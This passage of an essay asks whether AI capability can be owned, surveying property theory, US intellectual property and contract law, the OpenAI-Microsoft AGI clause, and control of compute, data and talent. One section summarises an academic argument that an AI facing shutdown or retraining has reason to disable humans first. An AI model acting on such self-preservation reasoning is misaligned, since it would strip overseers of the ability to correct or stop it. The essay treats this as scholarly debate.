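On Penner's account of property, a general capability would be hard to own. His book compares land with patents, and C4SIF (2025), a site that campaigns against intellectual property, reprints long extracts of the comparison. Nobody can list all the uses a landowner has for land. A patent holder's right covers one use, working the invention to produce goods for sale, and anyone else may study the invention, teach with it or build on it. Penner concludes that a patent is a monopoly defined by reference to an idea, not property in the idea. His comparison also shows that something can be property even if its uses can't all be listed, since land is the standard example of property.

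A grant of land doesn't have to list every use because land has a boundary, and strangers only need to know to stay outside it. Smith (2012), in *Property as the Law of Things*, argues that property law is organized around things to limit how much information people need. Larissa Katz's Jotwell review of Penner's later work makes a similar point, that people need to know very little to follow the duty not to interfere with what isn't theirs. A patent has no physical boundary, but it does have a specified use. A general capability has neither a boundary nor a specified use. It extends to tasks nobody specified in advance, so no grant could list them, and a stranger couldn't tell where the capability stopped.

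Penner notes that a true property right in an idea would oblige other people not to read about it or understand it, which nobody wants. A true property right in a general capability would be even stranger, because it would oblige other people not to become able to do whatever the owner's model can do. If the model could draft contracts, a student who learned to draft them would violate the owner's right.

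More practically, a government could license one company to train or run systems above some measured threshold and prosecute everyone else who tried. On Merrill's account, the licensee might well have property, because it could exclude others from a valued resource. Penner would presumably call the arrangement a monopoly. Either way, the right would cover making and running certain systems, and its value would depend on how willing the government was to enforce it and how far its enforcement reached.

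### Hiring the skill and owning the worker

People were paying for general capability long before computers existed. A hospital that hires a surgeon acquires a claim to her working hours and some authority over how she spends them, but it doesn't acquire her skill. It can't sell that skill to another hospital while she works there, and when she resigns she takes it with her, including whatever she learned at the hospital's expense.

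Penner thinks it harmless to speak loosely of rights in one's labour, but he does not count talents as property. Toomey agrees about talents but lists labour among the things people can own. Most employers would find this distinction familiar, since they pay for work and hope that the people able to do it will stay.

A customer of a hosted model is in roughly the same position as a hospital that employs a surgeon. The hospital owns its scalpels but not the surgeon, and the customer pays for the model's work without owning the model. Unlike the surgeon, however, the model does have an owner, or at least its file does. The developer can copy the model ten thousand times, keep it unchanged, sell it or delete it, none of which an employer can lawfully do to a person.

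The law of slavery gave slaveholders partial control over general human abilities by letting them own the people who had them. A slaveholder who owned a blacksmith could hire him out and keep the wages. So nothing in the nature of ability prevents an owner from controlling its use. Slavery was wrong because of what it did to people. But even a slaveholder did not own the skill of smithing itself, which anyone with a forge could take up.

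An AI capability is like a human skill in that other people can acquire it too. But the comparison does not extend to the AI system that has it, because a surgeon is free to leave only if the law regards her as a person.

### If the system had interests

Penner's first approximation of what can be property excludes legal persons and things significantly connected to someone's personality, such as kidneys. AI systems are not currently legal persons. Researchers have not settled whether any AI system has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, or how anyone would tell.

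Under Toomey's theory, agency alone can't exempt an AI agent from ownership. He writes that people don't own their friends and lovers because friends and lovers have their own agency, and the same reasoning might apply to an AI agent with its own aims. But he also counts organisms among ownable things, and a farmer owns a bull that has its own aims. Legislators and courts would have to decide whether to recognize the AI agent as a person, as they did with corporations.

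Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that people have a duty not to build robots with interests that their owners would be bound to respect. In her chapter "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), by which she meant servants that people own, she points out that robots are artefacts whose makers decide what they want and how they behave. A robot would therefore have such interests only if somebody chose to build it that way. She also argues that treating machines as persons would divert care from human beings and let manufacturers avoid responsibility for what they sell. In 2017, she and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued that companies could use artificial legal persons as shields against liability.

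Her argument is strongest where designers know what they are making. Developers of large models learn much about what they have made only by testing it afterwards, so a system might acquire interests that no one chose. In that case, perhaps its maker ought not to have built it, but that wouldn't settle whether he may delete it.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, reach the opposite conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) without relying on AI welfare. They are concerned about a capable system whose goals differ from those of humans. If the law treats it as property, people may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, so it has reason to disable them before they do. People can foresee this and have reason to strike first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's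 dilemma.

Their remedy is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as corporations do. A bare right not to suffer needless harm, of the kind that some animals have, would change little, they argue, because it gives the system nothing to gain by cooperating. Trade would. In a simplified version of the reasoning, attacking brings a single gain of *A* and ends all trade, while each year of peace brings a gain of *v*. If each side values next year's gain at a fraction *δ* of this year's, peace pays better when

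*v* / (1 − *δ*) > *A*.

If *δ* is 0.9, peace is worth ten times a year's trade. A system that is itself property gains almost nothing from trade (*v* is about zero), because its owner gets whatever it earns. Economic rights raise *v*, so a system that expects to keep trading would lose future gains if peace ended.

The inequality also shows where the proposal is weak. A system that could do everything people do, better and more cheaply, might have little reason to buy anything from them and could gain enormously by seizing their resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights have limits as a safety measure. But people worry most about the systems that are most likely to stop needing trade, so I think the proposal is strongest for systems below superintelligence.

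The two positions have different consequences for who controls AI. Under Bryson's, the company still owns its AI system, is responsible for what the system does, and keeps all the capability it has gathered. Salib and Goldstein's would make the developer more like an employer. The system could refuse work or go to work for a competitor, and over time it could grow rich. Power would then be just as concentrated, but in a machine instead of a company.

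If legislators gave AI systems economic rights, they would also have to decide who holds them. A surgeon is one person, but a single set of weights can run ten thousand times at once, with different notes and tasks in each run. If every run could own property, anyone with enough chips could create thousands of owners. If the weights were the owner, the thief's copy of Tern would have as good a claim to the property as the developer's copy.

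## What law and contract protect

A developer whose model is copied or imitated has to rely on existing law. In the United States, where most of the developers discussed here are based, that mainly means copyright, patents, trade secrets, contract and the law against hacking. These cover different things, and none covers a capability as such.

### Copyright in outputs and weights

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers probably have no copyright in their models' outputs or weights. Copyright would be useful to developers because it binds strangers as well as customers.

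Copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs on their own, because US law requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the model determines the rhymes and words, so the poem legally has no author. A user who edits or arranges the output heavily enough can hold copyright in that contribution, but this doesn't help the developer, who did even less than the user to shape the poem. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their rights in outputs, "if any", to their customers.

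Authorship is a problem for weights too. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the individual numbers, so the engineers are in much the same position as the person who wrote the prompt. Weights are also functional, and the Copyright Act excludes systems, processes and methods of operation. That rule goes back to Baker v. Selden (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system didn't stop others from using the system.

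Developers claiming copyright in model weights could point to object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates a program. Hardly anyone can read object code, yet a federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that copyright covered Apple's. Someone who copies weights also takes the whole file, not just the idea behind it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote. That seems right, but a developer whose staff made creative choices about the training data might still have a claim, just as an editor can have copyright in an anthology of other people's poems. Henderson and Lemley doubt that filtering the public web by machine is creative enough, or that a right in the collection would extend to what a model produces after training on it.

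There was still no settled precedent in 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Meta nearly tested the point in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

Copyright probably protects the ordinary software around a model, at least where people wrote it. That could include a harness like the one that made a large difference to Astra's scores, but a competitor can write its own software to do the same job.

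### Authors' rights against the weights

Whether a developer has rights in a model's weights is a separate question from whether authors have rights against weights that contain their books. For example, someone who photocopies a novel gets no copyright in the photocopy, but the novelist can still sue over it.

AI models can reproduce some of their training texts word for word, which researchers call memorization. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) ask whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. If it is, everyone who downloads the model's weights makes another copy of the work, even if nobody ever prompts the model to reproduce it.

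In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A Munich court found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, a ruling now under appeal. In London, a judge held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The rulings may not conflict, because the models, evidence and laws were different. US courts have not decided the question, although more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are pending before them.

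The difficulty for US law is that a model may produce a passage on one attempt and not on the next. A compressed music file also looks nothing like a song, but it gives the same song every time. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to be practical and to find a copy only where it is straightforward to get the work out. They call this unsatisfying as policy. It would also make the status of a file depend on the current state of extraction research, since new methods keep recovering material that older ones missed. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though his paper with Henderson hardly helps them.)

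US judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, so in principle copyright could give a novelist more control over a model's weights than it gives the developer. But the developer might have a defence in fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In 2025, two federal judges in California accepted that defence for training on books.

These suits also make it hard for developers to claim copyright in a model's weights by training the model to memorize text they wrote. A developer that called the weights a copy of its text would be conceding that models contain copies, which the authors suing it want to prove.

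### Patents and trade secrets

A patent lasts about twenty years, and in return the inventor has to publish how the invention works. A developer can patent a new training method, but what a model has learned is poorly suited to a patent. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) points out that learning accumulates gradually and out of sight, often through use, with no distinct act of invention. In 2025 the federal appeals court for patent cases held in Recentive v. Fox that merely applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data isn't patentable. A patent on one method also doesn't stop competitors from reaching the same capability with another.

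Trade secret law fits a hosted model better, and is probably the best legal protection for secret weights. It covers information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of Tern would probably qualify, and so would the details of how its developer trained it. The developer could sue anyone who stole the weights or knowingly bought stolen copies.

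Unlike a patent, a trade secret doesn't bind a competitor that discovers the same thing independently. A competitor may also reverse-engineer the method by studying a lawfully obtained product to work out how it was made. A developer that publishes its weights gives up any secret in them, although it may keep the training method secret.

### Terms of service

OpenAI forbids customers from using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. Customers usually accept such terms by ticking a box or by signing up on a page that displays a notice of them, and courts will often treat that as a contract. Courts are less certain to enforce the ban on developing competing models.

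The main obstacle is preemption. Congress decided what copyright covers and what it leaves free, and states may not create equivalent rights. Contract law is state law, so a defendant can argue that a contract forbidding people to copy uncopyrightable material creates such a right.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether companies can use contracts to control copying. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a man had bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, against the terms in the box. The court enforced the terms because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it. In 2022 another appeals court ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to use a contract to control copying. Henderson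 and Lemley think distillation is almost the same case, because an AI developer doesn't own its model's outputs either.

A developer could argue that a promise not to train a rival restricts how customers use the outputs, not whether they copy them. Courts that follow ProCD might well agree. Others might follow William Alsup, a federal judge in California, who in 2024 rejected the social network X's attempt to stop a company from collecting public posts. He thought X was building a "private copyright system" that would take away the public's right of fair use. AI developers rely on fair use when they train on other people's writing, so a judge may be unsympathetic to a developer that tries to deny it to a competitor.

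This may be why developers have been slow to sue. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court seeking damages or an injunction over such terms. A developer that won would help websites enforce their own terms against AI companies that train on their pages. A developer that sued would also have trouble proving its losses, and it couldn't use the contract against a company that got the outputs from somebody else. Terms against harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, have a better chance in court because they have less to do with copying.

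Developers of open-weight models have even less protection. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which let people use the model for almost anything. Those licences are copyright licences, so if there is no copyright in the weights, it is unclear what the developer is licensing. The operator of a hosted model can at least close the account of anyone who breaks the terms, without going to court.

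### Contracts that keep what a model learns

McCabe, a former chief intellectual property counsel at the outsourcing company Genpact, is more concerned with learning that goes from customers to developers. By "learning" he means the lasting changes that training and feedback leave in a system, such as new values for its weights. He argues that copyright law deliberately leaves these changes unowned, but developers keep them through contracts. He calls the results "contractual derivatives".

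Several ordinary contract clauses together let the developer keep what its system learns from customers. The developer sells a service, so the customer pays to use the system but owns no part of it. The contract gives the customer the output, but defines output as the text or images the model returns, which excludes anything the system learned. The developer reserves every right the contract doesn't mention, including any right to that learning. It also owns all improvements, even those that came from a customer's corrections. The customer promises not to extract the model or train a competitor on its outputs, and so has no way to recover what the system learned.

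McCabe imagines a bank that licenses a fraud-detection system. The vendor trains the system further on the bank's transactions and on its staff's judgments about which were fraudulent, and false alarms fall. When the contract ends, the vendor keeps the improved model and offers it to the bank's competitors.

McCabe accepts the force of the argument that the bank has lawyers, signed the contract, and got a better service while it lasted. But he says the bank couldn't see what the system was learning or put a price on it in advance, and that even large customers rarely get to negotiate these clauses. He wants courts to ask three questions. Does the contract give one side exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves unprotected? Could the customer see and value what it was giving up? Would enforcing the contract undermine copyright's refusal to protect systems and processes?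 Depending on the answers, a court might read the clause narrowly, refuse to enforce part of it, or enforce it as written.

McCabe relies on published terms and twenty years of negotiating such contracts, and the bank is hypothetical, so it's hard to tell how common the bank's problem is. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data by default. If so, the problem is smaller for their general models than for a system that a vendor adapts to one customer. The comparison with property is also limited, because the contract binds only the bank. Another vendor with good fraud data is free to build an equally good system. The bank loses the improvement it helped to make when it changes vendors.

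### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids people to enter a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. For years many courts applied it to people who had only broken a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed it in Van Buren v. United States (2021), which concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate. The Court held that he hadn't broken this law because he had permission to enter that part of the database, even though he misused it. A customer who logs in normally and then trains a rival model on the answers is in a similar position, unlike someone who gets in with a stolen password.

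Two other laws probably protect developers less than they appear to. In California, trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's movable property, requires damage to the computers themselves, though a judge let X pursue such a claim in 2024 after it alleged that scraping had caused server failures. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, so it does little for a developer whose lock protects no copyrighted work. The Copyright Office has also said that getting around a model's refusals doesn't count as breaking a digital lock.

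### A million purchased outputs

Suppose a competitor buys a million of Tern's answers and trains its own model on them. Several real developers say competitors have done this to them. In one version, the competitor opens an account in its own name, accepts the terms and pays. In the other, Tern's developer has already banned the competitor, which returns through hundreds of accounts under false names.

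| Claim | Account in its own name | Fake accounts after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the answers | Probably fails, since no human wrote them. | The same. |
| Copyright in the weights | Fails. The competitor never had the file. | The same. |
| Patent | Works only if the competitor uses a method that the developer has patented. | The same. |
| Trade secret | Weak. The developer sold the answers, and the law allows reverse engineering. | Better, because lying can be an improper way to obtain a secret. The developer must still show that it had a secret to take. |
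| Breach of contract | Uncertain. The competitor broke its promise, but the court may find the promise preempted. | Stronger. A rule against false accounts has little to do with copying. |
| Fraud | Weak, unless the competitor lied about something else. | Good. The competitor lied to get the service. |
| Computer access | Probably fails after Van Buren. | Plausible, particularly if the competitor got round technical blocks. |

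The false names and the ban account for all the improvement in the second column. The competitor trains its model the same way in both versions. A court could therefore award damages for the deception and leave the competitor with a model as capable as before, unless the developer also persuaded the court to restrict the model's use.

The trade secret claim may be stronger than the table suggests. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a federal appeals court held that a database of insurance quotes could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up single quotes online, and that collecting millions of them with a bot might be improper. Tern's developer could similarly argue that a million answers reveal something that a few hundred don't. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, whereas Tern generates its answers on request, and the developer willingly sold them.

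If a broker instead buys the answers and sells them to the competitor, any contract claim is against the broker, because the competitor never agreed to the terms. The broker may have no money to pay damages. The competitor may still be liable if it hired the broker to break the terms, because inducing a breach of contract can itself be unlawful.

These predictions are uncertain because courts have said little about such contracts. McCabe, writing in 2026, says courts have not yet examined AI contract provisions worth billions of dollars. In a related copyright case, Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing research tool. Ross appealed. If the ruling stands, it shows that training a competitor can infringe copyright. But human editors wrote those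 summaries, so the ruling would help Tern's developer only if a court first found copyright in Tern's answers.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make legal rights to AI depend on its general capability. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology. In 2023, OpenAI stated on its website that the licence and its other commercial terms with Microsoft did not cover AGI, which it defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI. The arrangement was meant to prevent an investor from controlling AGI, as Sutskever and Brockman had wanted to prevent Musk from doing.

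The AGI clause also let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had met a vague standard. Experts could disagree for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI had a financial reason to declare success early. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed in 2023 on a different test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors.

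That figure is easier to check than the definition on the website, but profit is a poor measure of capability. A system that can do nearly every office job might earn a fortune if only one company has it, and much less if five companies sell equivalents and compete on price. Its capability would be the same in both cases, so the profit test partly measures whether a company can keep competitors from offering an equivalent.

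Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would use. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

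In February 2026, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. In April they announced another amendment, under which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer depended on a judgment about AGI.

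The companies had good reason to prefer dates. If a panel had met in September 2026 to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, it would have had to decide which harness's score to count and how well performance on puzzle games predicts performance in paid work. Either company could have disputed those decisions, with billions of dollars at stake.

The October terms also distinguished confidential research methods from model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and gave Microsoft longer rights to the second group. One company can license any of these to another or withhold them. AGI appeared in the terms only as an event that would change who had rights to these assets.

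One provision concerned the capability directly. The October announcement said that Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI", which implies that it had earlier agreed not to. A company can promise not to pursue a capability, and for a time OpenAI seems to have had such a promise from one of the few firms rich enough to compete with it. But the parties still needed something they could measure, so the October terms limited the amount of compute for Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached.

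## Compute, data and talent

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft capped compute because both companies could measure it. Developers also need data, algorithms (the code and methods that turn data into a trained model) and skilled people. Nobody can own a general capability, but a company or state that held enough of any one input could decide who builds advanced AI and how much of it they run. The strength of that control depends on how easily people can count, withhold, copy, seize or replace the input.

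| | Chips and data centres | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Easy. Chips have known speeds, and big sites draw a lot of power. | Volume is easy to measure, usefulness isn't. | Hard. One page of code can matter more than a thousand. | Heads are easy to count, skill isn't. |
| Withhold | Easy. The holder can refuse to sell, rent or connect them. | Possible for private records, hopeless for published text. | Possible until someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers them. | Partly possible. A state can refuse a visa, but staff can resign. |
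| Copy | No. Somebody has to manufacture another chip. | Almost free. | Almost free, once written down. | No. Training a person takes years. |
| Seize | Easy for the state where they stand. | The state gets a copy, and others may keep theirs. | The same. | A state can detain a researcher, but can't easily make her do good research. |
| Replace | Slow. There are few suppliers. | Often possible, with other text or generated data. | Often possible, since different methods can reach similar results. | One person, usually. A whole team, rarely. |

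### Why compute is the easiest to hold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of why governments might try to govern AI through its hardware. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few companies can supply it. Compute is detectable partly because large clusters use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever has the chips can disconnect an unwanted user.

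Data and algorithms have what the paper calls a "copy problem": once a file is public, taking down the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and no other input to training "high" on any. They rate talent in the middle, except that skill is hard to quantify. Citation counts, for instance, favour older scientists.

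Another limitation, according to the paper, is that this works better for large operations than for small ones. Running one copy of a model takes relatively little compute, so it is very hard to find out which computers are running it. Even a satellite photograph of a huge data centre doesn't show what the machines inside are doing, and developers might learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

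The chip supply chain is the hardest part to get around. A company such as Nvidia designs an accelerator and usually has TSMC, in Taiwan, manufacture it. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A refusal at any of these stages can stop production, but no one company can make the chips alone. Some stages are more concentrated than others. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in the figures Sastry and colleagues used, but Google now designs most of its own accelerators.

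### Who has the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by how many operations it can perform relative to an Nvidia H100. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google alone, roughly a quarter of the total. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute for frontier systems.

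The companies that people most often accuse of controlling AI own surprisingly little of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories were using in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes where they get it:

| Laboratory | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Main source |
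|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own group |

The five medians add up to about 6 million. Epoch AI puts the world's operating total at roughly 16 million, so well over half of all AI compute was used for other things, such as recommending videos or serving other cloud customers. These figures are estimates from company filings and analysts' reports, and they exclude chips smuggled into China.

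OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same position as Tern's developer: they own their weights but use other companies' machines. Anthropic rents from Google, a competitor, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to both. A supplier has good reasons not to cut off a laboratory, since it would break a contract and lose a very large customer. But a laboratory that was cut off could not easily find a million accelerators elsewhere. Google owns many chips, but DeepMind gets only between a third and a half of them, according to Epoch's figures, and its researchers have to compete for the rest with Google's cloud customers and advertising business.

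### Training takes a stock, running takes a flow

To train a model, a developer has to perform a large, more or less fixed number of operations. If that number is *F*, and the developer has *n* accelerators that each perform *r* useful operations a second, training takes

*T* = *F* / (*n* × *r*).

President Biden's 2023 executive order (since revoked) required developers to report to the government when training a model took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training at that level would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips but almost eight years on 1,000, by which time the model would be obsolete. These figures assume that each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, some 40% of its theoretical peak.

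Training requires one organization to have a large number of chips for a few months. Afterwards the developer has the weights, and keeps them even if it loses the chips. Running the model requires compute for as long as anyone wants to use it. A state that withholds chips before training may therefore prevent a model from existing, but withholding them afterwards can only limit how much the model does.

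An actor that has a model's weights can still be severely limited by how many accelerators it has. Suppose two actors hold identical weights, and each running copy needs 10 accelerators. The actor with 100,000 accelerators can run 10,000 copies, and the actor with 1,000 can run 100. If each actor wants to check 10,000 programs for security flaws, and a copy takes one hour per program, the first actor finishes in an hour and the second in just over four days. The first actor's extra copies may not help at all with a proof in which each step depends on the previous one.

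More copies can also mean better answers. Sastry and colleagues mention that people can improve a model's performance by having many copies propose solutions and then choosing among them. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and someone can recognize a correct answer, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, 100 copies trying once each have a 9.5% chance and 10,000 copies have a 99.995% chance. The two actors have the same file, but on problems like this one they have very different capabilities. (Real attempts are not fully independent, as copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and for many problems there is no cheap way to recognize a correct answer.)

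In practice, an organization needs compute for experiments and for serving users as well as for final training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rival with only enough chips for one training run would therefore have to get everything right the first time.

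### The November 2026 chip rule

The United States has used its position in the supply chain mainly against China. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but the rules apparently let them rent time on those chips in Malaysia or Singapore, where data centres multiplied.

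The Commerce Department's export-control office tried to close that route with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know that it will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same goes for a data centre that already has the chips and later takes on such a customer. Operators with existing customers of this kind have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need one for any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what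 shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. (The rule says "Super Intelligence" throughout where it means AI, because an executive order replaced the term.)

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives the same figure.

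By the formula above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The same chips could run 75 copies of a finished model, at 10 chips a copy. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training, unless a company can rent just under 750 chips from each of a hundred unconnected operators. The rule makes this harder by adding together "linked" data centres that share work. The threshold hardly affects someone who already has good weights and wants to run a few dozen copies.

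It's also uncertain whether the bureau had the authority to make the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, and that it had supported a bill to give it more power over remote access. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade these rentals, but a court may disagree. In any case, US officials can't shut down a data centre in Malaysia themselves. They can refuse it further shipments of chips, which matters a great deal to an operator that hopes to stay in business but not much to one that already has all the chips it needs.

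The new rule also withdrew a general export control on model weights that nobody had enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials kept the rules about hardware and can still issue orders about particular models.

### Four kinds of data

Any developer could download much of the public web for a modest sum. Publishers have tried to regain control of their text by suing, blocking the programs that collect their pages and charging for access. Reddit, for example, licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024, reportedly for $60 million a year. But a developer still has the text it collected in 2022. These measures may even help the older laboratories, because newcomers now have to pay for text that the older ones took for free.

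Private records, such as a hospital's scans or a bank's fraud investigations, are easier to withhold because they were never on the web. Their holder can refuse to share them or can demand payment. Such records make a model better at particular work, but a general capability doesn't seem to depend on any one collection of them. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users also has a private collection of their conversations and corrections, which a new competitor can't download.

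Synthetic data is data that a computer generates. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, without seeing a human game, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. A language model can also write practice problems and solutions for its successor, but someone needs a way to discard the wrong ones, and models trained carelessly on other models' output can get worse. Where it works, synthetic data lets a developer replace human text with compute, which shifts some bargaining power from the owners of text archives to the owners of chips.

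Training environments have become more important as developers train agents. An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and a way to score the results. One example is a copy of an accounting program in which the agent has to close the month's books and an automatic check tests whether they balance. Specialist firms build and sell these environments. A departing employee could copy one, since it is only software, but writing good tasks and scoring them fairly takes people who know the work. Control over this kind of data therefore depends largely on employing people with that knowledge, such as accountants and programmers.

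### What skilled people know

Some knowledge, which philosophers call tacit, can't be fully written down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from written sources alone. They all needed contact with people who had built one. Researchers who train large models also have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which results from small experiments will hold at a thousand times the size, and whether a run that starts to go wrong will recover by itself. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of a large training run, which records dozens of restarts after hardware failures. The logbook is useful, but readers still have to guess why the engineers did one thing and not another.

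Algorithms often spread when the people who know them change employers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Sastry and colleagues note that it needed no more data or compute than others already had, so Google's contribution was mostly talent. All eight authors later left Google, several to found AI companies. Most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, so an employer there can protect its documents but has little control over where its staff take their skills.

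In 2025 companies bid more for AI researchers than ever before. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but a Meta executive said he was exaggerating. In July, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding software, and to hire its chief executive and some of his colleagues. Meta already had one of the world's largest collections of accelerators, but apparently thought it needed more talent too. A few of its recruits left within weeks despite the money on offer.

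States also compete for researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers who wrote the strongest papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. In 2019, 11% had worked in China and 59% in the United States. The United States can refuse visas or make them expensive, as it did in September 2025 with a $100,000 fee for new H-1B work visas, but this keeps talent from its own companies more than from China's. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half the researchers behind the main papers from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had never studied or worked outside China. Export controls could restrict these researchers' access to chips, but there was no comparable way to stop them from developing their skills.

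### OpenAI's board and its staff

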